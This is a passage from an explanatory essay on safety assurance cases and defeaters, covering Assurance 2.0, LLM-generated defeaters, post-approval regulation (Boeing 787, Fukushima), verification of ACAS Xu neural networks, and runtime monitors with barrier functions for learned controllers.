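That makes six doubts, counting separately the two about the review and the two about the trials' users and conditions. In the example, the team removes four and leaves the last two open. Goodenough and colleagues write the confidence in the claim as 4|6, read "four out of six", which is neither a fraction nor a probability that the claim is true. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases (2024)* describes another marker, "Is OK", which closes an inference when its premise and conclusion are logically equivalent, leaving no room for an undercutting doubt.

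The count is easy to misread. A lazy team that thinks of one doubt and removes it scores 1|1, or total confidence, while a careful team that removes nine of twelve scores lower. If the careful team then discovers a thirteenth doubt, its score falls even though the aircraft has not changed. Goodenough and colleagues recognise that the total is not very interesting and direct attention to the remaining doubts. This seems right, but it means the score adds little to a list of those doubts.

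People can always raise another doubt, so in practice a team stops when it considers a statement so obvious that no further doubt is credible. Under this rule, people who already believed the Nimrod aircraft was safe would have stopped early.

### Refute it, fix it or accept it

The Assurance 2.0 method keeps the usual positive argument and uses defeaters to attack it. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a developer or reviewer can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the case. The software then marks the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case.

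Someone then has to investigate. In the collision-avoidance case, a team could sharpen a vague worry about pilots into the statement that some crews take longer than 7.4 seconds, the delay at which separation falls below 400 feet. The investigation can end in three ways:

- **Refuted:** records from this cockpit show that crews respond in time. The original argument stands, and the investigation stays in the file for later reviewers who have the same worry.
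- **Sustained:** some crews are slower. The team has to change the argument or the system, for example by issuing the alert earlier.
- **Accepted as a residual doubt:** slow crews exist but are so rare that the team judges the risk insignificant. It records the doubt and its reasons for accepting it.

A sustained defeater leaves the claim above it unsupported, but not necessarily false. If crews respond more slowly than assumed, the argument fails, but an aircraft with a slow crew might still pass another safely because the other aircraft turned away.

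These rules can miss a wrong assumed value. The software counts an assumption as true once the team has labelled and justified it. It checks only the logic, so human reviewers have to judge the quality of the justification. The five-second delay could therefore remain in a logically valid case until somebody attached a doubt to it. A doubt labelled as residual counts as false. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is odd to gain confidence that a system has no faults by ignoring doubts that might reveal one. They justify this by arguing that the ignored doubts pose an insignificant risk, where risk is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences.

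They also show how such doubts accumulate. If the argument is otherwise sound and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the probabilities that each accepted doubt is correct, then

P(top claim is false) ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ.

A team that judges each doubt separately might consider every one negligible and never add them up. The same can happen with assumed values that are each 99% certain.

### Whether a case can be indefeasible

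A finished case in Assurance 2.0 should be indefeasible, by which Bloomfield and Rushby mean that its developers have examined the reasonable objections thoroughly enough to be confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". Doubts may remain if someone has consciously decided to accept them. A team can stop once its case meets this standard.

If this standard is read strictly, no interesting case could be shown to meet it, because nobody can list facts that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby concede something similar about hazards. In a case, developers argue that a system is safe against the hazards they found, which amounts to saying that they know of no circumstances in which it is unsafe.

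The standard is more useful for rejecting cases than for accepting them. By its definition, a case fails if it contains a known doubt that nobody has consciously settled, and a reviewer can check for that. The Nimrod's open hazards would have been enough to reject its case. The case for a braking device on a slow mine vehicle might come close to being indefeasible, since engineers could understand nearly everything the device does. For an airliner, indefeasibility is an aim, and for a learned controller it is doubtful even as an aim, because nobody can inspect the controller's weights for faults.

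### Checklists and cards

Since a case can only answer the doubts that people raise, researchers have tried to make the search less dependent on one reviewer's imagination. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched twenty years of literature and sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories. Their examples concern small drones:

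| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Context | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The data used to train a wind model left out the effect of tall buildings |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not cover the communications system |
| Structure | A short circuit damages the only transmitter |
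| Adversary | Somebody jams the radio |
| Uncertainty | Something nobody foresaw makes the drone misidentify an obstacle |

Few companies publish their safety cases, so the taxonomy rests on only six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own. Its categories overlap. A slow pilot could belong under context, validity of evidence or uncertainty, and there is no category just for a wrong number.

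The taxonomy wrongly gives "it has flown successfully in the last 100 flights" as an example of the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that past random events influence future ones. A hundred safe flights are evidence of reliability, though weak evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, they support a failure rate below about 3% per flight, if the flights were independent and conditions stay the same.

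Gohar and colleagues offer the taxonomy as a checklist and warn that fixed categories could discourage people from thinking of new problems. They leave user tests for later work.

A year later, much the same team reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater after someone finds it (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026, *Defeater Cards*). The criteria cover where the defeater came from, who examined it and with what expertise, why it matters, what was done about it, and what arguments people made, including rejected ones. The card has a heading with the defeater's type, version and status, followed by six sections: what, why, who, when, where and how.

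One of the paper's two case studies concerns a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The original argument rested on the assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one, but the card records that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. The other case study concerns a program encoded in DNA molecules, for which the card identifies assumptions about how quickly the molecules react.

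The trigger and the residual risk may be the most useful fields for an assumed value. On a card for the five-second delay, engineers could record that they must review the value if the cockpit display changes, and list the crews it doesn't cover. The ordinary assumptions log, whose final status is "closed", has no obvious place for either.

The cards also take time to fill in, and a team could misuse them through what Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking", which means recording many harmless doubts to make a case look well tested while leaving out the serious ones. Their two examples show that the format can be used in different fields, but no one has yet tested whether it helps reviewers find errors.

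### Language models as critics

Someone still has to apply a checklist to hundreds of claims, and several teams have tried using a language model to do it. Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one at a time, without describing the systems. The case for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams had 61 claims and 103 defeaters written by people. The other case, for a drone's battery, had 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

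Two reviewers compared the model's answers with the human ones. The model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%.

The misses matter more here than the total, because the model had trouble with defeaters aimed at unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider relied on detecting a 10 MHz signal. A human analyst had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it, but the model missed this defeater. Asking why a pilot should take five seconds challenges an assumption in the same way. When the reviewers asked for more ideas about the battery, however, the model produced five plausible defeaters that the human analysts had overlooked, including the possibility that birds might attack the drone and force it to keep dodging.

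In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works. Eight described a test of effectiveness, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had demonstrated it. Some tests only asked models about notation that online manuals explain. Others compared a model's output with published examples that might have been in its training data. Many of the supposed defeaters were also ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which a standard safety analysis should find anyway. Graydon and Lehman therefore ask how much the search for defeaters adds to that analysis, and whether a printed checklist would work as well as a model.

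Another obstacle is that experts disagree about what a good defeater is. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an adaptive cruise control and the collider. Two reviewers had scored each one from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

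*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The best result was 0.442, for where the flaws in the cruise control lay. On why those flaws mattered, the reviewers agreed 56% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 57%, so kappa was slightly below zero.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the scoring and report an average accuracy of 0.84 out of 1, which overstates how well it works. They tested it mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored differently, and they appear to have counted a match with either reviewer as correct, since agreement with each reviewer separately was much lower. If one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, either score would count as correct. The version they analysed most closely also gave the top score to nearly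 everything, including 40 of 42 explanations in the cruise-control case.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model could find. But using a stronger model would not resolve the disagreement between reviewers, and without agreed answers it is hard to measure whether one model is better than another.

### What happens after approval

A regulator can't reopen a whole case every time someone has a doubt, so both industries have procedures for deciding which problems need action. These procedures developed around conventional systems.

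In the US, aircraft manufacturers must report certain serious failures, such as a fire caused by a faulty system, to the FAA within 24 hours of learning of them. Airlines also report faults they find in service. If the FAA decides that a condition is unsafe and likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict those aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA can temporarily ground a fleet in extreme cases, as it did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019.

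The Boeing 787 is a clear example of an assumed value being defeated in operation. Boeing had estimated that a cell in one of the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent about once in ten million flight hours. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, it happened twice before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. At the estimated rate, 0.0052 events would be expected in that time and the chance of two or more would be about one in 74,000, so a wrong estimate was a far more likely explanation than chance.

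Boeing redesigned the battery and put it in a steel enclosure that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The FAA let the 787 fly again that April, although investigators had not established what caused the short circuits. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the regulator treated the defeater as sustained, required a change to the system, and accepted the unknown cause as a residual doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. It is harder to claim this benefit for a learned controller, because retraining it to fix a fault can change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

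Nuclear operators have separate procedures for errors in an analysis and for faults in equipment. American reactor operators use approved computer models to calculate how hot the metal around the fuel would get if the reactor lost its coolant. When someone finds an error in such a model, federal rules (10 CFR 50.46) require the operator to estimate its effect. If the calculated peak temperature changes by more than 50 °F, the operator must notify the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The operator reports smaller errors annually. The operator must also add up the sizes of successive errors without letting them cancel out. An error that raises the temperature by 30 °F and one that lowers it by 25 °F count as 55 °F, although together they change the result by only 5 °F. This is a good rule because each error is a sign that the model is unreliable,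 whether it raises or lowers the result.

For equipment, staff make an operability decision about whether the item can still do what the safety analysis needs it to do. For example, the tank must hold 1,500 cubic metres, and its operating limit is 1,530 because the gauge may read 30 too high. Suppose an engineer discovers that the gauge can read 50 too high. At a reading of 1,560, the tank still holds at least 1,510 cubic metres, so it is operable. A reading of 1,540 meets the written limit, but the tank may hold only 1,490. If staff cannot show by other means that there is enough water, they have to treat the level as too low, and the company has to get the limit corrected.

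Many countries, including Britain, also require a periodic safety review, usually every ten years, in which the operator compares the whole plant with current standards and knowledge. A review can catch slow changes that trigger no report, but ten years is a long time to wait if somebody already suspects that a number is wrong.

Teams with several open defeaters have to choose which to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends having a way to rank them so that new threats found after deployment get attention quickly. For the ranking to help, someone must also be required to act on it.

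### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) got permission to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966 with a design that assumed a tsunami no higher than 3.1 metres above the reference sea level. The figure came from the highest water recorded at a nearby port, after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. A short record is poor evidence of how large a wave could arrive. In 2002, a new method from Japan's civil engineering society increased the working value to 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised some of its pump motors.

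That same year, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2008 TEPCO commissioned a calculation of the consequences, which moved a model of a destructive 1896 earthquake south to that stretch. It produced a wave of up to 15.7 metres, while the ground around the plant's four oldest reactors was at 10 metres.

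Later investigations found that in July 2008 TEPCO's managers decided to ask the civil engineering society for a study, which would take years, and to keep the existing value until then. They doubted the estimate because it placed an earthquake where none was known, and a seawall would have been very expensive. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the area around those reactors to roughly 11.5 to 15.5 metres. The water disabled most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

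So the company had found a rebutting defeater almost three years before the Fukushima accident. It was reasonable to ask experts to check the finding, but wrong to treat the old value as valid until they finished. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an uninvestigated doubt leaves the top claim unsupported, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, whereas at Fukushima it was on the people who doubted the old value. Japanese law at the time also gave the regulator no clear power to make existing plants meet new findings.

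A rough calculation shows why doubting the estimate was not enough. The research body put the chance of such an earthquake at about 6% in thirty years for any particular stretch of the trench, or 0.2% a year. If TEPCO's managers had been 90% sure that the body was wrong, and every such earthquake flooded the plant, the remaining 10% would still have left a flooding risk of 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000. A common international target for existing reactors is no more than one severely damaged core in 10,000 years. The managers would have needed to be about 95% sure to meet that target, even if no other kind of accident were possible.

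Japan's Supreme Court, however, ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable, because the earthquake was far larger than predicted and a seawall designed from the estimate would probably not have kept the water out. One justice dissented, arguing that the company could also have made its buildings watertight. The ruling is a good reason not to assume that the accident was easily avoidable. But it concerns whether a particular repair would have worked, and a safety case also has to show that the plant is safe to run before anyone makes the repair.

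### Thin evidence for assurance cases

The Nimrod caught fire despite having a safety case, which raises the question of whether such cases make systems safer. In a 2011 paper, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases had received little careful evaluation and that a document meant to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. She preferred analyses that set out to show how a system is unsafe.

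Defenders of assurance cases can point to the fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha, though its cause is uncertain. They can also say that alternatives such as DO-178C haven't been tested in controlled trials either. Aviation's good safety record isn't evidence that writing the safety argument down helps, because manufacturers mostly leave that argument implicit.

A better answer is to accept Leveson's criticism and change the method. Eliminative argumentation starts from the reasons a system might be unsafe, which is close to what she asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby cite reports of its successful use on real systems, but those reports come from people who used the method and do not compare it with an ordinary safety analysis of the same system.

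Researchers could make this comparison without waiting for accidents. They could plant known errors in a realistic case, such as a response time taken from the wrong kind of cockpit, and count how many reviewers find them with a conventional analysis, with a checklist and with a structured search for defeaters. Because the researchers would know which numbers were wrong, they would not have to settle the disagreement over what makes a good defeater.

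## Proofs and runtime monitors for learned controllers

A reviewer usually can't settle a doubt about a learned controller by reading its weights. Engineers can instead try to prove that the controller never steers the system into danger, or install a runtime monitor, a simpler device that overrides the controller near a safety limit. A proof covers every situation in a mathematical model, which no number of tests can do. A monitor works even if nobody understands the controller. Both need assumed values because they rely on a model of how the system, such as an aircraft or reactor, behaves.

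Much of the research on such proofs uses ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which avoids collisions by turning left or right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 GB even after being shrunk by a factor of about 180. One manufacturer's latest flight management computers have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Together, the networks have about 600,000 weights and fit in less than 3 MB.

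These networks are prototypes based on an early version of ACAS Xu and have not been fielded. They are also relatively easy to check among learned controllers, because engineers can compare them with the table.

### Checking one answer or a whole encounter

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives an example of a property of a network alone: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn. Verification software can check this for every speed and distance in a stated range by searching for an input that breaks the rule. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

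The search is hard because each neuron in these networks either outputs zero or passes its input on, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain that the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Many tools therefore calculate outer limits on the network's output, and split the range of inputs into smaller pieces when the limits are too loose to give an answer.

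A proof of this kind gives little assurance against collisions, because the turn could come too late or the network could cancel it a second later. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes such properties as "sanity checks".

Closed-loop verification proves a property of how a controller and a model of what it controls behave together over time. Julian and Kochenderfer demonstrate it on two open-source systems of their own, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They divide the possible encounters into small cells and use verification software to find every advisory the network could issue in each cell. From those advisories and some limits on how aircraft move, they calculate every cell the two aircraft could occupy one second later, then repeat the calculation for each following second. The system is safe under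 the model if the aircraft can never reach a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the calculation does reach one, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated cells can include situations the aircraft could not actually reach.

This kind of proof does not require the network to agree with the table. The VerticalCAS networks reduce 1.22 GB of scores to 103 KB and choose the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time, but a different advisory does no harm if the aircraft still miss each other. The proof does depend on the model of the aircraft:

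| Part of the model | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Other aircraft, in the vertical analysis | It flies level |
| Other aircraft, in the horizontal system | It turns by at most 1 degree a second |
| Speeds in the horizontal system | 200 and 185 feet a second throughout |
| Own aircraft, after an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute | It accelerates upward at between 8.33 and 16.2 feet per second squared until it reaches that rate |

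The last row leaves out crews that respond to "climb" by descending, as 24% did in the Boston recordings. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can include a delayed response or a sensor error. They also widened the limits on the aircraft's motion until the proof failed. This is in effect a sensitivity analysis, and it may be the most useful result for an assurance case.

With wide enough limits almost any system fails, since an unsafe state counts as reachable however unlikely it is. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, use probabilities to get a more informative answer. For each cell *c*, they calculate an upper bound on the chance of a collision:

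P(*c*) = max over *a* in *A*(*c*) of Σ T(*c*′ | *c*, *a*) P(*c*′).

Here *A*(*c*) is the set of advisories the network might issue in cell *c*, and T is the assumed probability of moving to cell *c*′ next. If the network could issue two advisories in one cell, the calculation uses the worse one.

Suppose the only possible advisory in a cell is to climb. If the crew climb, the aircraft move to a cell with a collision risk of 0.1%. If they do not, the aircraft move to one with a risk of 2%. If 10% of crews fail to climb, the bound is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. If 24% fail to climb, the bound nearly doubles to about 0.56%, although the network is the same.

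### Collisions that simulation could miss

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions over their whole range of speeds, under assumptions that favor the networks. In their model, the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the aircraft receiving advisories follows each one perfectly and at once. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe in these.

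They first rounded every position, speed and angle to a grid, which makes a network behave like a large table. They then divided all possible collisions into

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

groups, by position, the speed of each aircraft, heading, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were staying at the same height. From each group they worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began outside the system's range of 10 nautical miles. They usually found one within a minute. When they replayed these encounters on the original networks, without the rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

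In one encounter, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range but could not get out of the way. In a more worrying one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path, and the networks turned it back toward that path. Evaluations of collision avoidance systems often compare the number of near-collisions in simulation with and without the system. A system can do well by that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

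Another encounter points to a possible cause. A few seconds before the collision, the command changed from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the other aircraft passed directly behind and its bearing value jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this jump explains many of the errors in their own horizontal networks. They suggest replacing the angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly, but have not yet tried this.

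Simulation alone could have missed some of the failures. Bak and Tran ran many batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number earlier researchers had used to evaluate the networks. When both aircraft were at the same height, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were approaching each other's height, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none.

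Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet a second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so an operational design domain limited to the proven speeds would exclude almost every unmanned aircraft. The original networks failed in one encounter at 964 feet a second.

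### Storing the network's mistakes

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a study of a different approach, the safety net. They run a network at every point on the table's grid and compare its advisory with the table's. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the right advisory in a second, smaller table. In operation, the software looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the current state is not there.

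They built safety nets for versions of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS:

| System | Grid points | Network correct | Size of networks | Size of smaller tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Every advisory on the grid is then correct by construction. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives for learning assurance, including one on performance in unseen cases, because the grid contains no unseen cases. Between grid points, the software rounds to the nearest one, while the original tables interpolate, and the guarantee does not cover the difference. The safety net also reproduces any errors in the table, including those that result from assuming the wrong pilot delay.

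The memory saving is less impressive than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB that ACAS Xu's larger table would need, but their safety nets keep only the best advisory at each grid point and discard the scores. Plain tables storing the same advisories at one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, each smaller than the corresponding safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format might reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB.

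The approach could still be worthwhile at full scale, but nobody has shown that yet. A single part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in each part of the horizontal system here. Christensen and colleagues present their figures as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to estimate the size of a certified product.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

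Few learned controllers are as small as these. The language model that Lee and colleagues trained to move control rods has 360 million parameters, about 600 times as many as the 45 ACAS Xu networks combined. Marzari and colleagues note that many verification tools assume neurons follow straight-line rules, which the transformer architecture behind language models does not satisfy.

The most thorough methods are slow even for small networks. In one comparison in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every input for which a vertical collision-avoidance network would give an unsafe answer. A statistical method mapped 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The statistical map can show developers where to collect more training data, but it can't prove safety. Researchers have no standard benchmarks for proofs over whole encounters, and most methods for these proofs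 assume that the behaviour of the aircraft or vehicle is already known.

When a proof fails, somebody has to change the controller, and retraining can introduce new faults elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to change only the decisions that cause the failure. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and choose one action per cell. Verification runs forward until the system could enter an unsafe state, then the software looks for a better action. If it finds none, perhaps because a car is already too close to brake in time, it goes back one step and tries again. Once it has found actions that avoid every failure, it changes the corresponding cells and repeats the verification.

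Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers for cruise control, a docking manoeuvre and a small simulated car. The car's controller had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a failure, which by the 3/*n* rule still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Verification found a possible violation after three time steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. They cannot tell whether the original fault was real, because the calculation overestimates where the car could go.

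In the cruise-control test, the method repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car ahead. When the team retrained the controllers with an existing method instead, none was completely safe in tests. But the car ahead never changes speed in this benchmark, so the proof would not apply if that car braked. All three systems have few variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

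### How a runtime monitor works

Engineers who can't prove enough about a network can leave it unproved and guard it. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. In a drone that must stay above a minimum height, it would work like this:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action, such as descending at a certain speed.
2. A monitor combines the drone's measured height and speed with a model of its motion, and works out whether the drone could still be kept safe after that action.
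3. If it could, a switch passes the action to the controls. If not, the switch gives control to a simple, verified fallback, which might level off and climb.
4. The controller gets control back once the drone is safely away from the limit. In a latched design, the fallback keeps control for longer, until the drone meets some stated condition.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not the controller. They could use the same monitor with a controller found by evolutionary search, because the monitor needs only the controller's output.

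A monitor can also adjust the command instead of replacing it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analyse a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. Their monitor looks for the safe command *u* that is closest to the command the network wanted:

minimise ‖*u*(wanted) − *u*‖², subject to the safety condition.

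The safety condition uses a barrier function *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. Often *h* has to depend on more than the current distance from the limit. For example, an aircraft could be just outside the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to stay outside it, so *h* has to account for how quickly the aircraft can slow down. That deceleration is also an assumed parameter.

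In its simplest form, the condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive setting. Far from the limit, *h* may fall quickly. Closer to the limit it has to fall more slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, *h* stays at or above *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), which never reaches zero.

Hobbs and colleagues' equations contain no disturbances. To allow for wind, engineers can require the condition to hold for every disturbance up to a bound *d*, which someone must choose.

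### A downdraught stronger than the bound

Suppose that *h* is the drone's height in feet above its minimum, *u* is its commanded vertical speed through the air, and *w* is the vertical speed of the air itself, both in feet a second. Then d*h*/d*t* = *u* + *w*. The engineers set *α* to 0.1 per second and assume that the air never sinks faster than *d* = 5. In the worst case *w* is −5, so the monitor has to enforce

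*u* ≥ 5 − 0.1*h*.

At 100 feet, the controller can descend at up to 5 feet a second. At 50 feet it can only fly level, and at the minimum height it has to climb at 5 feet a second.

Now suppose that the controller is as bad as possible and always asks for the fastest descent. If the air sinks at 5 feet a second, the drone's height above the minimum is 100e^(−0.1*t*), so the drone gets closer and closer to the limit but never crosses it. If the air sinks at 8 feet a second, the height is instead

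*h* = 130e^(−0.1*t*) − 30.

The drone crosses the limit after about 15 seconds and ends up 30 feet below it, even though the monitor has no fault and enforces its rule the whole time. In general, the drone's final distance below the limit is the error in *d* divided by *α*.

An error in the altimeter has a similar effect, and the two add up:

| Air sinks at | Altimeter error | Where the drone ends up |
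|---|---|---|
| 5 feet a second | None | At the limit |
| 8 feet a second | None | 30 feet below |
| 5 feet a second | Reads 40 feet too high | 40 feet below |
| 8 feet a second | Reads 40 feet too high | 70 feet below |

With the monitor, these results depend on assumptions about the air and the altimeter rather than on the network's weights. This is usually better, because people can measure downdraughts and calibrate altimeters but can't check whether a weight is right. The assumptions log still needs entries for the downdraught bound and the sensor error, each with its own evidence.

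A very large bound would make the monitor intervene unnecessarily. With *d* = 20, it would make the drone climb whenever it was less than 200 feet above the minimum, even in still air. Comparing the drone's motion with the model's predictions might be a better safeguard. At the limit, the model predicts that the drone will not sink, so if it is sinking at 3 feet a second, *d* must be too small or something else in the model must be wrong. European researchers proposed a similar check for TCAS after Überlingen.

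Some researchers train a second neural network to serve as the barrier function when they cannot write one down. Marzari and colleagues point out that engineers then have to verify the second network.

Even the well-guarded flight test that Hobbs and colleagues describe needs many conditions. The aircraft fly by day, in clear weather and away from other traffic. The leader flies a planned manoeuvre and may depart from it only by a bounded amount, which plays the same role as *d*. The aircraft with the neural network also has its own safety trips and a safety pilot who can take over at any time. In their hazard analysis, the team checked whether each command, including the monitor's own, could be dangerous if given, omitted, given too early or too late, or held for too long or too short a time.

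### From fighter aircraft to a reactor on paper

ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes how to use this design to keep an aircraft within safe limits when it contains functions too complex to verify. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, consider its 2017 and 2021 editions the first recommendations for certifying a system through runtime monitoring. They think monitoring is the most likely near-term route to certification for advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

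The best evidence from operational use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. It has no machine learning, and the untrusted controller is the human pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to Hobbs and Li.

This system also relies on assumed values, such as how hard the aircraft can pull up. In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second, the aircraft loses about 210 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up and about 280 in a 4 g pull-up. Adding a large margin would make the system interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In one study, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system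 off.

In November 2026, engineers at the American company MSBAI proposed a monitor for a much harder case, a nuclear reactor small enough for a helicopter to carry. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a system that would control the reactor by rotating drums around its core, each with one side that absorbs neutrons. A learned model would suggest how to turn the drums, and the system would give these suggestions less weight if the model's predictions diverged from the reactor's measured state. Before moving any drum, the system would simulate about 100 variations of the suggested action with a simplified physics model. If the action would break a limit on reactivity or temperature, the system would reject it, however highly the learned model had ranked it. Conventional protection would then take over, and a human supervisor would get an alert.

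Grosvenor and colleagues call the physics gate a research target and report no measurements of it. Their working prototype controls a simulated reactor, using equations that treat the core as a single point with one temperature. They have compared more detailed calculations with published experiments, and one result came within 0.06% of the measured value. But those experiments covered steady conditions, such as the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, while the gate would have to judge rapid changes. Even if all 100 variations passed and were a random sample of everything that could differ, up to about 3% of such variations could still fail under the 3/*n* rule.

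Another experiment by the same company suggests why a hard limit is worth having. In a simulation of teams of aircraft, the developers made flying too close together one of several penalties instead of setting a fixed minimum distance. A later version of the controller succeeded in 70% of its missions, up from 56%, but collisions occurred in 3.9% of simulations, up from 2.1%.

### Whether to trust the learned part

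Grosvenor and colleagues give the learned model no authority over safety. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to rely as little as possible on learned components. In its strictest form, their approach does not rely on the network for safety at all and rests the whole case on conventional guards. The alternative is to assure the network itself through its data, training, tests and proofs, as AMLAS and the safety nets do. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two approaches and accept that many systems will need some of each.

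Taking no credit works well when conventional instruments can measure everything the guard needs. A navigation system can tell whether a drone is inside its permitted airspace, and ordinary software can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the job to make this possible, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track so that it does not have to recognise pedestrians in traffic.

A self-driving car on a public road has to recognise pedestrians, and nobody knows how to do that reliably without machine learning. A runtime monitor that checks the car's actions against a map of nearby objects can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the map. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle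 and unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path.

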